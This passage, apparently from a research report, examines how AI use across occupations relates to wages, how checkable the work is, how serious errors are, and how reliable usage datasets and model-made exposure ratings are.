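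People tend to use more computing on tasks from higher-paid occupations. Anthropic (2026) reported in June that conversations about marketing managers' tasks used about 2.5 times as much text as those about editors' tasks, and marketing managers earn roughly twice as much. The relationship is loose, however. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks used a twentieth as much text.

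Checkability fits the usage data much better than total market size does. Computer and mathematical workers are 4% of American employees and account for about 30% of Claude use. Managers are 7% of employees, are also highly paid, and account for 4% of sessions. If use followed total wages, managers would be ahead. Their work is harder to check, since nothing like a test suite exists for a decision to reorganise a department.

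Lee and colleagues come closest to comparing the effects of money and capability in one regression. Across 681 occupations, weighted by employment, a version of Eloundou and colleagues' ratings alone explained 44% of the variation in their skills score, while wages and education together explained 35%. All three explained 53%. Including the ratings shrank the effect of wages by about 40%, so part of the apparent effect of high pay was due to feasibility. Among jobs that need a master's degree or more, the score fell as pay rose. Lee and colleagues suggest that such work may be hard to specify in advance, or that professionals can resist codifying it.

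Wages are only one part of market size. Another is N in the formula, the number of times a year that firms do the task, which is missing as a predictor. Surgeons' pay is high, but a hospital has few surgeons, so a model that uses only pay will overestimate the market.

None of these studies includes how serious an error would be in a regression alongside capability and market size. "Consequence of errors" is one of the 35 traits that Agarwal and colleagues scored. Its correlation with use is no lower than −0.131, the value for repetition, because only predictability had a lower correlation than repetition. But tasks where errors have serious consequences also tend to be complex, and complex tasks attract use, so the simple correlation could hide a real deterrent effect.

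Mouchel and colleagues gave their models workplace facts, news and reasoning instructions. Two of the facts are relevant here, the worker's responsibility for the health and safety of others and the importance of being exact. With these additions, the models' scores correlated more closely with AI use across occupations but were slightly worse at ranking individual tasks. Because the researchers added everything at once, the effect of the two facts alone is unknown.

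The missing regression is feasible because O\*NET covers responsibility and exactness for hundreds of occupations, the government publishes employment and pay, and Anthropic publishes usage data. The regression might still find little, since people read most answers before acting on them and few errors therefore go uncaught. Researchers can also rarely tell from a conversation record whether anyone checked the answer.

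### Whose use and whose ratings

Most of these results describe the customers of one company, Anthropic. Somerstep and colleagues' analysis of public ChatGPT conversations provides a partial check. It also found heavy use in computing, finance and the arts and little in legal services. In the nine occupations where the researchers also tested an AI agent, the agent could do more than people used AI for. But arts work ranked first, whereas programming did in Anthropic's data, and only 0.4% of occupations used AI for at least three quarters of their tasks, compared with about 4% in Anthropic's data. Neither dataset covers lawyers' use of specialised legal products.

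Each dataset also covers a short period. Anthropic (2026) based its March report on a single week in February. By June the company had noted that long-running agents were doing more of the work and that chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people use AI. A task that moved from chat to an agent could look abandoned in the transcripts.

Models made most of the ratings, which are fragile. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, changed only the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, and more than 20% of tasks got a different label. Giving the models evidence to read reduced that share to under 1.6%. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite a comparison in which three leading models agreed on only 57% to 73% of labels, though on Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's own index, three models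 ranked occupations almost identically. The 2023 ratings put between 5.5 million and 74.1 million American workers in highly exposed jobs, depending on how much credit researchers give a task that needs extra software.

The usage records cover conversations with Claude, so physical work such as driving is almost entirely absent. Of the six deployments, only coding assistants appear in them directly. Dishwashing jobs have no recorded Claude use, and that figure would not change if a restaurant replaced all its dishwashing staff with robots.
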